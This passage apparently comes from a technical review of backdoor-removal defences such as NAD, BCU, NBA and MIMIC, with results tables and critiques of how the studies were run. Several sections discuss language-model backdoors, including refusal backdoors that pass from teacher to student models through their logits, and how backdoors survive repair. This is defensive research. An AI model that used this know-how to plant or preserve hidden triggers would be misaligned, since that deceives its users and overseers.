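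The share of training data that the attacker poisoned also matters. In their supplement, Pang and colleagues report that the ASR of BadNets after BCU was between 3.0% and 5.0% at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but 19.3% at 20%. They suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general and that the student inherits this bias.

The student's clean accuracy of 88.6% limits how much of the ASR such a bias can explain. Even if every error on clean images put an image from another class into the target class, only 12.7% of the clean images from other classes would be misclassified this way. At least a third of the remaining ASR must therefore depend on the trigger. The ASR also rose with the poisoning rate, from 4.5% to 9.9%, for a backdoor that has no single target class.

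### Soft and hard labels

The teacher's probabilities for the less likely classes might help the student or might carry traces of the backdoor. Pang and colleagues tested this by replacing the probabilities (soft labels) with the teacher's most likely class (a hard label) and training the student with cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-10 images, hard labels gave an average ASR of 2.77% and an accuracy of 90.50%, compared with 3.74% and 91.59% for soft labels. WaNet again accounts for the difference in ASR, with 3.16% for hard labels and 9.86% for soft ones. The other five attacks averaged 2.69% with hard labels and 2.52% with soft ones. Soft labels may have transferred some of WaNet's backdoor.

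The teacher classifies over 90% of clean images correctly for most attacks, so its hard labels mostly match the true ones. BCU with hard labels is therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning of a partly reset network. In the same experiments, fine-tuning without a reset hardly weakened the clean-label attack, while the reset student with hard labels had an ASR of 1.86%. This suggests that most of the repair comes from the reset, and that the teacher mainly replaces the missing labels.

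### Images from another distribution

A method that needs no labels can also use images that belong to none of the network's classes. Pang and colleagues repaired their CIFAR-10 networks with traffic signs from GTSRB, small everyday photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet++, a more varied set of 20,000 everyday images in 1,000 classes that they compiled. The table shows the ASR after repair, in per cent.

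| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blend | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| IAB | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Clean-label | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| SIG | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| WaNet | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
| Average ASR | 3.74 | 17.99 | 15.32 | 9.71 |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

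For half of the attacks, unrelated photographs worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images. The failures were large and occurred with triggers that slightly change the whole image. Blend kept an ASR of 61.75% with Tiny-ImageNet, and WaNet kept 83.89% with GTSRB. Pang and colleagues suspect that the simple circles and triangles on GTSRB's traffic signs set off the same response as WaNet's warp, and that some photographs contain faint noise similar to the triggers of Blend and SIG. Adding more images from Tiny-ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet++ increased the ASR of Blend, SIG and WaNet.

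More varied images seem to help remove the backdoor. In a test with 2,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet++, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes increased. Greater variety may also explain the much better result for Blend with Tiny-ImageNet++ in the table, although that set was also larger.

A defender could not have detected the failure on Blend from clean accuracy, which was 92.88% with Tiny-ImageNet images and 93.16% with CIFAR-10 images. The failure also occurred with hard labels instead of soft ones, leaving an ASR of 69.48%. The backdoor may have survived in the four-fifths of the weights that BCU kept, or the student may have relearned it from the teacher's outputs. These experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because every student started with most of the suspect network's weights.

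### Which layers hold the backdoor

BCU resets deep layers most because Pang and colleagues expect this to break the link between trigger and target class with less loss of ordinary ability. Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which arrange points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Each point represents an image's activations just before the final layer.

In a network with the BadNets backdoor, the clean images form ten clusters, one for each class, and the triggered images form separate clusters. After BCU resets the student's weights but before any training, the clean clusters are still visible. During training, these clusters tighten and the triggered images move into the clusters of their true classes.

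Pang and colleagues also reset one of the network's four groups of blocks at a time. Resetting the first or second group broke up the clean clusters, while resetting the third or fourth preserved them and partly dispersed the triggered images. They conclude that resetting the shallow groups did not break the link between trigger and target class for BadNets, but they conclude the opposite for Blend in their supplement. The layers that matter for this link may therefore differ between triggers.

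These plots are weak evidence about the repaired network after training. An even reset scattered the clean images as well, yet after training it gave almost the same accuracy and ASR as BCU's ratios. A stronger test would reset each group separately, train the student, and measure the ASR.

Studies of detection provide another kind of evidence. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li compared triggered images with clean images of the target class at every layer. They averaged the clean images' activations to find the centre of the class, then measured each image's cosine similarity to that centre. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern, whatever their overall strength.

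In the second half of the network, the clean images approach the centre first, and the triggered images follow only once the trigger takes effect. The difference between them is therefore greatest at one of the later layers, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. This is not always the last layer before the classifier. In a GTSRB network with the BadNets backdoor, triggered and clean images had become similar again by that last layer.

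The defender can estimate which layer is critical without having the trigger. It is usually the layer where clean images move most sharply towards their class, or one of the two layers before it. A detector that used these three layers caught 98.09% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.34% of clean ones, averaged over six attacks.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *DUP*, a 2026 study of detection and repair, Hu, Ding and colleagues tried to detect triggered sentences from the activations in either the first or second half of a model. They measured success by AUC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The second half gave a higher AUC in all 12 combinations of four attacks and three models. With rare-word triggers in the Llama model, for example, the AUC was 51.31% for the first half and 90.16% for the second. But the first half was sometimes almost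 as good. With a fixed-sentence trigger in BERT, an older language model, the AUC was 99.15% for the first half and 99.92% for the second.

The backdoor may be stored earlier in the network than the layer where clean and triggered inputs separate, because a difference at a late layer results from all the weights up to that point. An early filter may detect the checkerboard, and later layers may turn that signal into the answer "airplane". Changing the weights at either stage could break the backdoor. The detection results support resetting deep layers, since that is where the trigger begins to determine the class, but they don't show that shallow layers are free of the backdoor.

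### Weighting layers by mutual information

A defender can avoid keeping any of the backdoored network's weights by starting from a randomly initialized student. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for image encoders. Its method, MIMIC, uses the backdoored encoder as the teacher and sets how strongly the student should imitate each of the teacher's layers.

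It bases this decision on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the output $F^l$ of layer $l$ and the encoder's final features $z$, it is

$$I(F^l; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid F^l),$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the features and $H(z \mid F^l)$ is what remains once the layer's output is known. Han and colleagues train a small network to estimate this quantity on clean images. It rises with depth in their measurements, and they conclude that most benign knowledge is near the output. On triggered images, the estimate stays close to zero in every layer.

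MIMIC turns the estimates $m_l$ into layer weights:

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma(m)},$$

where $\bar m$ and $\sigma(m)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the layers, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. Suppose four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. Their weights are then 0.33, 0.78, 1.22 and 1.67. Estimates of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 would give the same weights, because the formula considers only relative differences. The student's loss combines these weights with NAD's attention loss. It also includes a term that matches the teacher's final features and a contrastive term, which makes the features of two altered versions of the same image similar.

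Han and colleagues support the weights with a proof that mutual information with the final features cannot decrease with depth. But in a network with fixed parameters, each layer's output completely determines the final features, so $H(z \mid F^l)$ is zero and the true mutual information is the same at every layer. The proof therefore doesn't explain the measured increase, which must come from the estimator, probably because the relation is easier to detect near the output.

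The low values on triggered images also have a simpler explanation than the location of the backdoor. If the trigger gives all images nearly the same final features, there is little uncertainty about $z$ to reduce. The weights may still be useful in practice, but they don't identify the layers that contain benign knowledge.

Han and colleagues used 2,000 clean images and tested classifiers built on the repaired encoders. Against BadEncoder, an attack designed for encoders, the average ASR fell from 97.67% to 8.14%, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%. Part of this accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor, because MIMIC also raised a clean encoder's accuracy on house numbers from 57.01% to 75.32%, though it slightly lowered accuracy on two other tasks. On ordinary classifiers with the BadNets backdoor, the method left an ASR of between 0.01% and 5.77% but lowered accuracy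 by about six points, which Han and colleagues attribute to the random student.

In their ablation, a student that learned only from the feature-matching and contrastive terms had an ASR of 69.04%. It had started with random weights and trained on clean images, so it must have acquired the backdoor from the teacher's features. Adding the attention loss and the layer weights reduced the ASR to 1.36%.

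### When a teacher's outputs carry the backdoor

*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied the same problem with logits. Its students were new networks, usually smaller than the teacher, so a backdoor could reach them only through the teacher's outputs. Little of the backdoor transferred when distillation used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The ASR was below 5% for seven of ten triggers, and the highest was 17.8%.

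Data-free distillation gave very different results. It is meant for users who have a trained network but none of its training data, and who therefore have to use substitute images. In one version, ZSKT, a second network generates images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible:

$$\max_{x}\; \text{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big).$$

Here $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for image $x$. The student then learns the teacher's answers to those images. If only the teacher has a backdoor, an image with something like the trigger makes the two disagree strongly, so the search can rediscover the trigger by itself. The table covers the five triggers that passed most easily through ZSKT. Each cell gives the student's ASR, then its clean accuracy, in per cent. ABD is Hong and colleagues' defence.

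| Trigger | Clean CIFAR-10 images | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 4.3 / 74.6 | 96.9 / 71.9 | 0.7 / 68.3 |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 | 1.7 / 72.9 | 96.8 / 80.9 | 33.3 / 71.7 |
| Trojan, watermark | 11.1 / 77.5 | 93.9 / 82.7 | 22.5 / 78.2 |
| Blend | 4.3 / 78.0 | 74.4 / 77.0 | 23.1 / 71.5 |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 | 17.8 / 72.6 | 57.2 / 80.5 | 9.3 / 75.2 |

The backdoor could also pass to the student when the teacher had no part in choosing the images. Hong and colleagues trained students on patches cut from a single large photograph, and the students had an ASR of 99.6% for the BadNets grid and 100% for the Trojan watermark. An image without the trigger can therefore still carry the backdoor if the teacher's output for it depends partly on the internal response that the trigger produces. This seems more likely for images unlike the training data, because they contain no object the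 teacher was trained to recognize. BCU's failures with Tiny-ImageNet and GTSRB fit this explanation, although retained weights could also have caused them.

The first part of ABD shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers and checks whether its prediction for an image changes. Shuffling usually breaks ordinary classification, which depends on many channels, but a backdoor may depend on only a few and survive. The defence therefore gives less weight to images whose predicted class stays the same, or trains the generator to avoid making them. The second part searches for a single small disturbance that changes the student's predictions for many images, then trains the student to ignore it.

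The first part works when the shuffled network happens to respond to the trigger. Alone, it reduced the BadNets grid's ASR to 0.3% but left the Trojan watermark's at 57.0%. With both parts, the watermark's ASR was 22.5%. The loss of accuracy varies widely. For students trained on patches, ABD reduced the watermark's ASR from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%.

If a defender can detect triggered inputs, the backdoored teacher can also serve as an example to avoid. Hu and colleagues start the student as a copy of the teacher and reverse the usual distillation loss on inputs that their detector has flagged:

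$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\,\text{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(S(x),\,y\big),$$

where $x'$ is a flagged input, $x$ is a clean one with label $y$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. Training pushes the student's answers to flagged inputs away from the teacher's and keeps its answers to clean inputs correct. In tests on movie reviews, with four attacks and four language models, the ASR after repair was at most 5.81%. Without the reversed term, the backdoor largely remained.

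De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that most existing backdoors in language models do not pass to a distilled student, although backdoors designed to survive distillation can.

Students can inherit a backdoor far more strongly from a teacher's logits than from its written answers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that makes them refuse requests, then trained clean students on data that contained no examples of the backdoor. With the most transferable of four triggers, students trained on the teacher's written answers refused an average of only 1.12% of triggered requests. Students trained on its logits for the same prompts refused 57.5% on average, and as many as 85.5%. A written answer shows only the word the teacher chose at each point, while the logits also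 show small changes in the probabilities of all the other words. The effect also depended on the prompts, and students trained on logits for sequences of numbers refused only 5% on average.

A student can also learn a backdoor from the training data without inheriting it from the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a rare string that made the teacher refuse. The researchers trained some students without a teacher, on human answers to the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones. When the string was always at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well this way as by distillation. The smaller Qwen student refused only about 10% of triggered requests without a teacher, compared with 62% when it learned from the teacher's text and 95% when it also had the teacher's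 logits.

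## Attention, features and outputs compared in the same experiments

NAD, ARGD and BCU come from separate studies with different networks, attacks and settings, so their published success rates don't show which loss works best. Experiments in which the same researchers applied several losses to the same attacks are more useful, but there are only a handful, and in most of them other things changed along with the loss.

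### Raw activations and attention maps

The largest gap between two losses comes from Li and colleagues' BadNets test, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.44% after matching raw activations and 3.81% after matching attention maps. They don't report trying different weights for the feature loss.

The weight $\beta$ matters because the two losses differ greatly in size. The attention loss at one layer can't exceed 1.41. But if each of the 4,096 activations in the last group differed from the teacher's by 0.1, the unnormalised distance between the feature maps would be $\sqrt{4096 \times 0.1^2} = 6.4$. With the same $\beta$, a feature loss without normalisation would therefore restrict the student far more. So the result shows that matching raw activations can preserve a backdoor, but not that it always does.

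In a related comparison in *NBA*, Ying and Wu (2023) found that their repair, which matches Gram matrices, generally worked better than a version that matched feature maps. They think feature maps contain too much redundant information.

### Gram matrices, changes between layers and logits

NBA, or neural behavioral alignment, uses the same pairing of teacher and student as NAD, and the same WRN-16-1 network. Ying and Wu used 5% of the training data as the clean set and the same six attacks and poisoning rates as Li and colleagues. They added three distillation losses to the ordinary classification loss:

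- The **Gram loss** is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and student's Gram matrices at each layer.
- The **between-layer loss** compares how much the Gram matrix changes from one layer to the next. For each network it computes $M^l = \|G^l - G^{l+1}\|_2^2$, then penalises the difference between the teacher's value and the student's.
- The **logit loss** compares the two networks' output probabilities at a temperature of 5.

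In WRN-16-1, the number of channels doubles from one group of layers to the next, so Gram matrices from different groups have different sizes. Ying and Wu don't explain how they subtract matrices of different sizes.

The ablation covers every combination of the three losses. Its figures appear to be averages over the six attacks, because the result for the complete method equals that method's average in the main comparison.

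| Losses | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | 3.41 | 83.38 |
| Between-layer | 3.08 | 82.99 |
| Logit | 3.40 | 79.37 |
| Gram and between-layer | 3.86 | 83.86 |
| Gram and logit | 4.32 | 82.09 |
| Between-layer and logit | 4.62 | 82.82 |
| All three | 2.55 | 83.91 |

Used alone, the three losses removed the backdoor about equally well, with 0.33 points between the best and the worst. Every pair did worse than either of its members alone, yet all three together did best. It is hard to see why the losses would interfere in pairs but not when all three are combined, so chance is a more likely explanation. In Li and colleagues' tests, two equivalent NAD runs differed by 5.39 points. Averaging over six attacks would reduce that difference to about $5.39/\sqrt{6} \approx 2.2$ points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst results in this table.

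The difference in accuracy is larger. A student that matched only logits was about four points less accurate than one that matched only Gram matrices. But the logit loss has a weight of 0.1, while the other two have a weight of 2. Its gradients also shrink by a factor of about 25 at a temperature of 5, and Ying and Wu don't multiply the loss by $T^2$ to correct for this. If they kept these settings in the ablation, the logit run was close to plain fine-tuning.

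Its accuracy fits that explanation, since plain fine-tuning reached 80.07% in the main comparison. But its ASR doesn't fit, because fine-tuning left an ASR of 7.45%, more than twice as high. The ablation doesn't include a run with none of the three losses, which would show whether some other difference in training had lowered the ASR.

The accuracies are surprisingly high. The backdoored networks averaged 81.08% before repair, so the student trained with all three losses gained almost three points from a small fraction of the training data. The paper gives this student's attack success rate as 2.55% in the tables but 3.2% in the text.

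Another component of the complete method changes the images instead of the loss. For each clean image, Ying and Wu search for a small disturbance that makes the student misclassify it. In a backdoored network, the disturbance often makes the network assign the image to the target class, and the resulting activations resemble those produced by the trigger. The student then learns to respond to the disturbed image as the teacher responds to the original.

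This component alone left an ASR of 0.53% but lowered accuracy to 77.24%. Combined with the ordinary clean images, it left an ASR of 1.52% and an accuracy of 81.14%. Using the attacker's actual trigger in place of the disturbances gave almost the same result, 1.38% and 80.89%. However, a clean network with 81% accuracy would itself have an ASR of about 2% on CIFAR-10, so these experiments can't distinguish between repairs that bring the ASR this low.

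Ying and Wu also compared NBA with earlier methods and found an average ASR of 1.52% after NBA, 2.77% after ARGD and 4.68% after NAD. They claim a consistent advantage of at least one percentage point, but in their results NBA's ASR on SIG was only 0.19 points below ARGD's, and on Blend NBA was a point less accurate. With only 1% of the training data, ARGD did better.

### Adding relations between layers to attention matching

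Xia and colleagues added ARGD's losses one at a time. The average ASR was 6.29% after fine-tuning, 5.70% with the attention loss at each layer, 3.03% when the edge loss was added and 2.41% when the embedding loss was added too. Clean accuracy at the same four stages was 79.31%, 79.04%, 79.88% and 80.38%.

Attention matching alone hardly improved on fine-tuning and slightly lowered accuracy. The edge loss made the largest difference, but Xia and colleagues never tested it without the attention loss, so it is unclear whether the two losses work only in combination.

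The loss weights may also have changed between these steps. The result for the attention loss alone is the same as NAD's in the main comparison, which used NAD's published settings, where the attention loss weight $\beta$ is typically in the thousands. ARGD gives all its losses a weight of 1. Unless the code scales the losses differently, the improvement from 5.70% to 3.03% combines the effects of adding the edge loss and giving the attention loss a much smaller weight. Running NAD with a weight of 1 would separate the two effects.

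### Attention matching and logit matching with a reset

Pang and colleagues provide the most reliable averages because they repaired 14 backdoored networks for each attack and dataset. They ran every method on ResNet-18 with 2,500 clean images and 100 epochs of training. Each figure is the ASR after repair, in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: fine-tuning | NAD | BCU | GTSRB: fine-tuning | NAD | BCU |
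|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9.70 | 4.67 | 3.00 | 99.99 | 9.22 | 0.02 |
| Blend | 5.20 | 5.06 | 4.90 | 5.45 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| IAB | 9.46 | 2.17 | 1.96 | 58.91 | 46.94 | 0.15 |
| Clean-label | 97.14 | 52.74 | 1.81 | 67.68 | 37.82 | 0.86 |
| SIG | 5.41 | 1.88 | 0.91 | 96.59 | 96.64 | 1.59 |
| WaNet | 0.98 | 1.03 | 9.86 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average ASR | 21.31 | 11.26 | 3.74 | 54.87 | 31.83 | 0.54 |
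| Average clean accuracy | 91.98 | 91.82 | 91.59 | 99.81 | 99.83 | 97.05 |

BCU's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from the clean-label attack. Without that attack, the averages would be 6.15% for fine-tuning, 2.96% for NAD and 4.13% for BCU, making NAD the best of the three. On GTSRB, BCU did far better than NAD on three attacks and clearly better on BadNets. The most extreme case was SIG, where NAD left the backdoor completely intact. Pang and colleagues had tripled the strength of SIG's stripes to make the attack work on traffic signs.

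BCU is less accurate on GTSRB because it doesn't use labels. The methods that use labels raised accuracy from 97.91% to more than 99.8%. These methods learned from clean images that Pang and colleagues took from the original test set, which the researchers also used to measure accuracy.

The comparison doesn't show that logits are a better target than attention maps, because BCU also resets about a fifth of the weights, uses the unrepaired network as its teacher and leaves out the classification loss. Pang and colleagues' test with hard labels suggests that the reset matters more than the logits. Applying NAD's loss to a student with the same reset would compare the two targets more fairly.

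The ranking also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. When BadNets poisoned 10% of the data, NAD left an ASR of 4.7% and BCU 3.0%. At 20%, NAD left 1.6% and BCU 19.3%. The order also reversed for an attack that moves each class to the next one, where raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% changed the ASR from 11.6% to 7.9% with NAD and from 7.2% to 9.9% with BCU.

Finally, Pang and colleagues tested four attacks on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.7%, NAD 1.6% and BCU 2.4%, so distillation had almost no advantage. The four attacks did not include the clean-label attack, on which fine-tuning did worst on CIFAR-10. The clean set may also have been unusually large, with 300 images per class compared with 1,000 per class for training the backdoored networks.

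### Three different results for plain fine-tuning

The value of distillation depends on how well fine-tuning works without it. Li et al., Xia et al. and Ying et al. all fine-tuned WRN-16-1 networks with 5% of the training data but got very different results. The table gives the ASR (%) after fine-tuning and, at the bottom, the average after NAD.

| Attack | Li and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Ying and Wu |
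|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18 | 4.56 | 6.46 |
| Trojan | 71.76 | 3.57 | 5.61 |
| Blend | 36.60 | 3.08 | 5.23 |
| Clean-label | 75.08 | 11.42 | 7.32 |
| SIG | 9.18 | 9.12 | 11.29 |
| Refool | 14.38 | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Average after fine-tuning | 37.36 | 6.29 | 7.45 |
| Average after NAD | 7.22 | 5.70 | 4.68 |

The average ASRs after NAD are fairly close across the three studies, but NAD's advantage over fine-tuning is 30 points in the first study, 0.6 in the second and 2.8 in the third. Fine-tuning alone achieved 67% of NAD's reduction in ASR in Li and colleagues' experiments, 97% in Ying and Wu's and 99% in Xia and colleagues'.

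Weak attacks might explain Xia and colleagues' result, since their clean-label attack succeeded only 45.94% of the time before repair. But weak attacks can't explain Ying and Wu's result, because all six of their attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time before repair. Fine-tuning still reduced the success rate of their clean-label attack from 98.15% to 7.32%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same attack's success rate fell only from 99.21% to 75.08%.

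The other two repair methods that Li and colleagues tested gave similar results in Ying and Wu's experiments. The average ASR after fine-pruning was 67.00% in Li and colleagues' study and 64.14% in Ying and Wu's. After mode connectivity repair, it was 25.59% and 20.78%, respectively. This suggests that the backdoored networks were similar and that the difference comes from how each group carried out fine-tuning.

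Comparing fine-pruning with fine-tuning alone gives another clue, because fine-pruning also ends with fine-tuning. In Ying and Wu's experiments, fine-pruning left an ASR of 64.14%, while fine-tuning alone left 7.45%. The fine-tuning stage may have been much gentler after pruning, which is a simpler explanation than pruning making the backdoor harder to remove. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the two methods left almost the same ASR, 22.55% with pruning and 21.31% without.

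### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights, could cause much of this variation. Because a backdoored network already fits clean images well, a low learning rate leaves it close to where it started. At 0.1, NAD's initial rate, training can first damage the network and then rebuild it using only clean images, as it did in Li and colleagues' epoch-by-epoch tests of NAD.

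Pang and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01 but ran NAD with the settings in its released code. If those settings include the published learning rate of 0.1, NAD's rate was ten times the baseline's. This difference could account for some of NAD's advantage on the clean-label attack, where the attack success rate was 52.74% after NAD and 97.14% after fine-tuning. The length of training doesn't explain the gap, since both methods ran for 100 epochs.

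A much lower learning rate leaves even a simple backdoor in place. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with the BadNets backdoor at a learning rate of 0.001, using a 0.6% clean set. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 98.92% to 92.70%. With a vision transformer, the ASR after fine-tuning was similar, at 93.09%. Yang and colleagues chose this learning rate so that the ordinary classification loss could not remove the backdoor by itself.

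That choice makes their experiment a cleaner test of a loss than most of the distillation studies. Their method has no teacher. It first estimates which class is the attacker's target, $c$, and then adds a penalty on clean images from the other classes:

$$\max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j + m\big).$$

The penalty is zero only if the target's logit $z_c$ is at least $m$ below the highest other logit. A trigger that raises the target's logit by 8 relative to the others would overcome a margin of 5 but not 10. In the experiment, margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 left ASRs of 69.57%, 42.77%, 35.97% and 4.84%, while clean accuracy stayed above 96%. These runs also omitted the classification loss for images of the suspected target class.

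Lowering the target class's logit may often also restore the correct prediction. Huo and Wolter (2025) found in *NT-ML* that the true class was among a BadNets network's two highest-ranked classes for more than 80% of triggered images. At least for BadNets, a loss on clean images can remove a backdoor that fine-tuning leaves intact under nearly the same conditions. Similar tests of attention, feature and logit matching at a low learning rate would show how much those losses contribute by themselves.

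Li and colleagues' main comparison is the best evidence that attention matching adds something to fine-tuning at a high learning rate. They gave the fine-tuning baseline the same settings as NAD, including the learning rate, and attack success was still 30 points higher with fine-tuning alone. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Ying and Wu found a gap of that size, although both also started at a learning rate of 0.1. In their experiments, fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Attention matching still helped in Ying and Wu's experiments, removing about half of the remaining attack success that ordinary errors don't explain.

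### NAD's results in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use NAD as a baseline for a new defence, which gives researchers little reason to tune it carefully. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a version of ResNet-18 against attacks, most of which poisoned only 1% of the training data. Yang and colleagues poisoned the usual 10% but gave the defender only 1% of the test set, which would be 100 images for CIFAR-10.

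The table shows NAD's ASR by attack, in per cent, from six studies. All results are for CIFAR-10 except the Refool tests by Li and colleagues and by Ying and Wu, which used GTSRB. A dash means the study didn't include the attack.

| Study | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Clean-label | SIG | Refool | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4.77 | 19.63 | 4.04 | 9.18 | 2.52 | 3.18 | – |
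| Xia and colleagues | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.33 | 9.56 | 11.78 | 4.02 | – |
| Ying and Wu | 3.55 | 3.26 | 2.77 | 8.55 | 5.69 | 4.27 | – |
| Pang and colleagues | 4.67 | – | 5.06 | 52.74 | 1.88 | – | 1.03 |
| Amula and colleagues | 4.92 | 99.76 | 3.84 | – | 6.81 | – | 10.87 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.44 | 9.83 | 3.50 | 32.93 | 11.19 | – | 2.71 |

NAD works consistently against BadNets and Blend, after which the ASR is never much above 5%. Against Trojan, the ASR after NAD ranges from 3% to almost 100%. Against the clean-label attack, it stays below 10% in all three studies of the small WRN-16-1 network, but is 33% and 53% in the two studies of ResNet-18.

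Low attack success rates (ASRs) don't always mean a successful repair, because accuracy can fall too. In Amula and colleagues' tests, NAD lowered accuracy from about 93% to 81% on Blend and 82% on SIG. On Trojan, where the backdoor survived, accuracy stayed at 93%. This pattern resembles using a large $\beta$ in some runs and a small one in others, though differences between the attacks might also explain it. Fine-tuning kept accuracy above 93% on Blend and SIG but left ASRs of 92.40% and 83.87%.

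Harder datasets made this problem worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, Amula and colleagues found that NAD lowered average accuracy from 57% to 36% and still left an average ASR of 78%. In a face-recognition task where a mask was the trigger, NAD reduced the ASR from 99.69% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary faces the network recognised from 69.23% to 28.12%. On GTSRB with the BadNets backdoor, NAD left an ASR of 57.30%, compared with 51.80% for fine-tuning.

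The low poisoning rate may explain part of this. Amula and colleagues conclude that many repairs become less reliable when the attacker poisons only a little data. Consistent with this, fine-tuning and NAD both left higher ASRs at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 20% in Pang and colleagues' results.

Newer attacks are also harder to remove. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 23.15% after NAD, only slightly below the 24.64% after fine-pruning. Two recent attacks account for much of NAD's average. ASR after NAD was still 33.44% for LIRA, which learns a nearly invisible trigger, and 91.73% for DFST, which trains the network to respond to a complex change in the image's features. DFST also had the lowest accuracy after repair, 66.27%.

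NAD did better in Yang and colleagues' ImageNet tests with ResNet-34, leaving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.96% over seven attacks, which did not include DFST. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 1,200 images, and the ASRs with 1,100. That suggests 12 classes with 100 images each, far fewer than ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

Yang and colleagues also tested three backdoors that become active only when the network is compressed. They applied NAD before compression. After compression, the ASR was 1.12% and 19.70% for two backdoors that depend on rounding the weights, and 27.34% for one that depends on pruning.

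### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The last table collects the main comparisons. The middle columns give the percentage ASR after repair, averaged over the attacks unless the row names one. The averages for Amula and colleagues cover their six attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Fine-tuning | NAD | Other losses | What else differs or is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, BadNets | 17.18 | 3.81 | Raw activations: 98.44 | The weight of the feature loss |
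| Li and colleagues, six attacks | 37.36 | 7.22 | – | They set $\beta$ separately for each attack |
| Xia and colleagues | 6.29 | 5.70 | Attention, edges and embeddings: 2.41 | The weight of the attention loss |
| Ying and Wu | 7.45 | 4.68 | Gram: 3.41; between-layer: 3.08; logits: 3.40; all three: 2.55 | Loss weights; no ablation run without distillation |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 21.31 | 11.26 | Logits with a reset: 3.74 | The reset, teacher, labels and probably learning rate |
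| Pang and colleagues, GTSRB | 54.87 | 31.83 | Logits with a reset: 0.54 | The same |
| Amula and colleagues | 64.57 | 34.45 | – | Accuracy: 93.23% after fine-tuning, 89.10% after NAD |

NAD has a lower average ASR than fine-tuning in every row. This is good evidence that it helps at least somewhat, although part of the gain may come from the learning rate or from lower accuracy. There is much less evidence for ranking attention maps, Gram matrices and logits.

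A fair comparison would start from the same backdoored networks, several for each attack, and use the same clean images, teacher, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. It would include runs with no distillation loss, at both a high and a low learning rate. It would also test each loss with and without resetting the student's weights.

The attention, feature and output losses differ too much in size to share a single weight. Researchers could increase each loss's weight until clean accuracy had fallen by a fixed amount, such as two points, and then compare the attack success rates (ASR). Choosing the weights this way would make the comparison fair and would use only information that a real defender has. Measuring ASR on clean networks with similar accuracy would show how much of the remaining ASR is due to ordinary errors.

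Such a test would take little compute by current standards. Five losses, six weights, six attacks and 14 networks per attack make 2,520 runs. With NAD's schedule of about 390 updates per run, the total is roughly a million updates, about as many as training 13 small CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs each. Testing two learning rates, with and without a reset, would multiply this by four, which is still less compute than training the 84 backdoored networks.

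## Why matching attention might carry over benign behaviour

Li and colleagues found that matching attention maps on clean images removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning or matching raw activations did. They give three reasons: an attention map adds up effects scattered over many channels, it sends a gradient to backdoor neurons, and it regularises the student. Ying and Wu instead attribute the removal to the student forgetting the backdoor.

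### Adding up a scattered effect

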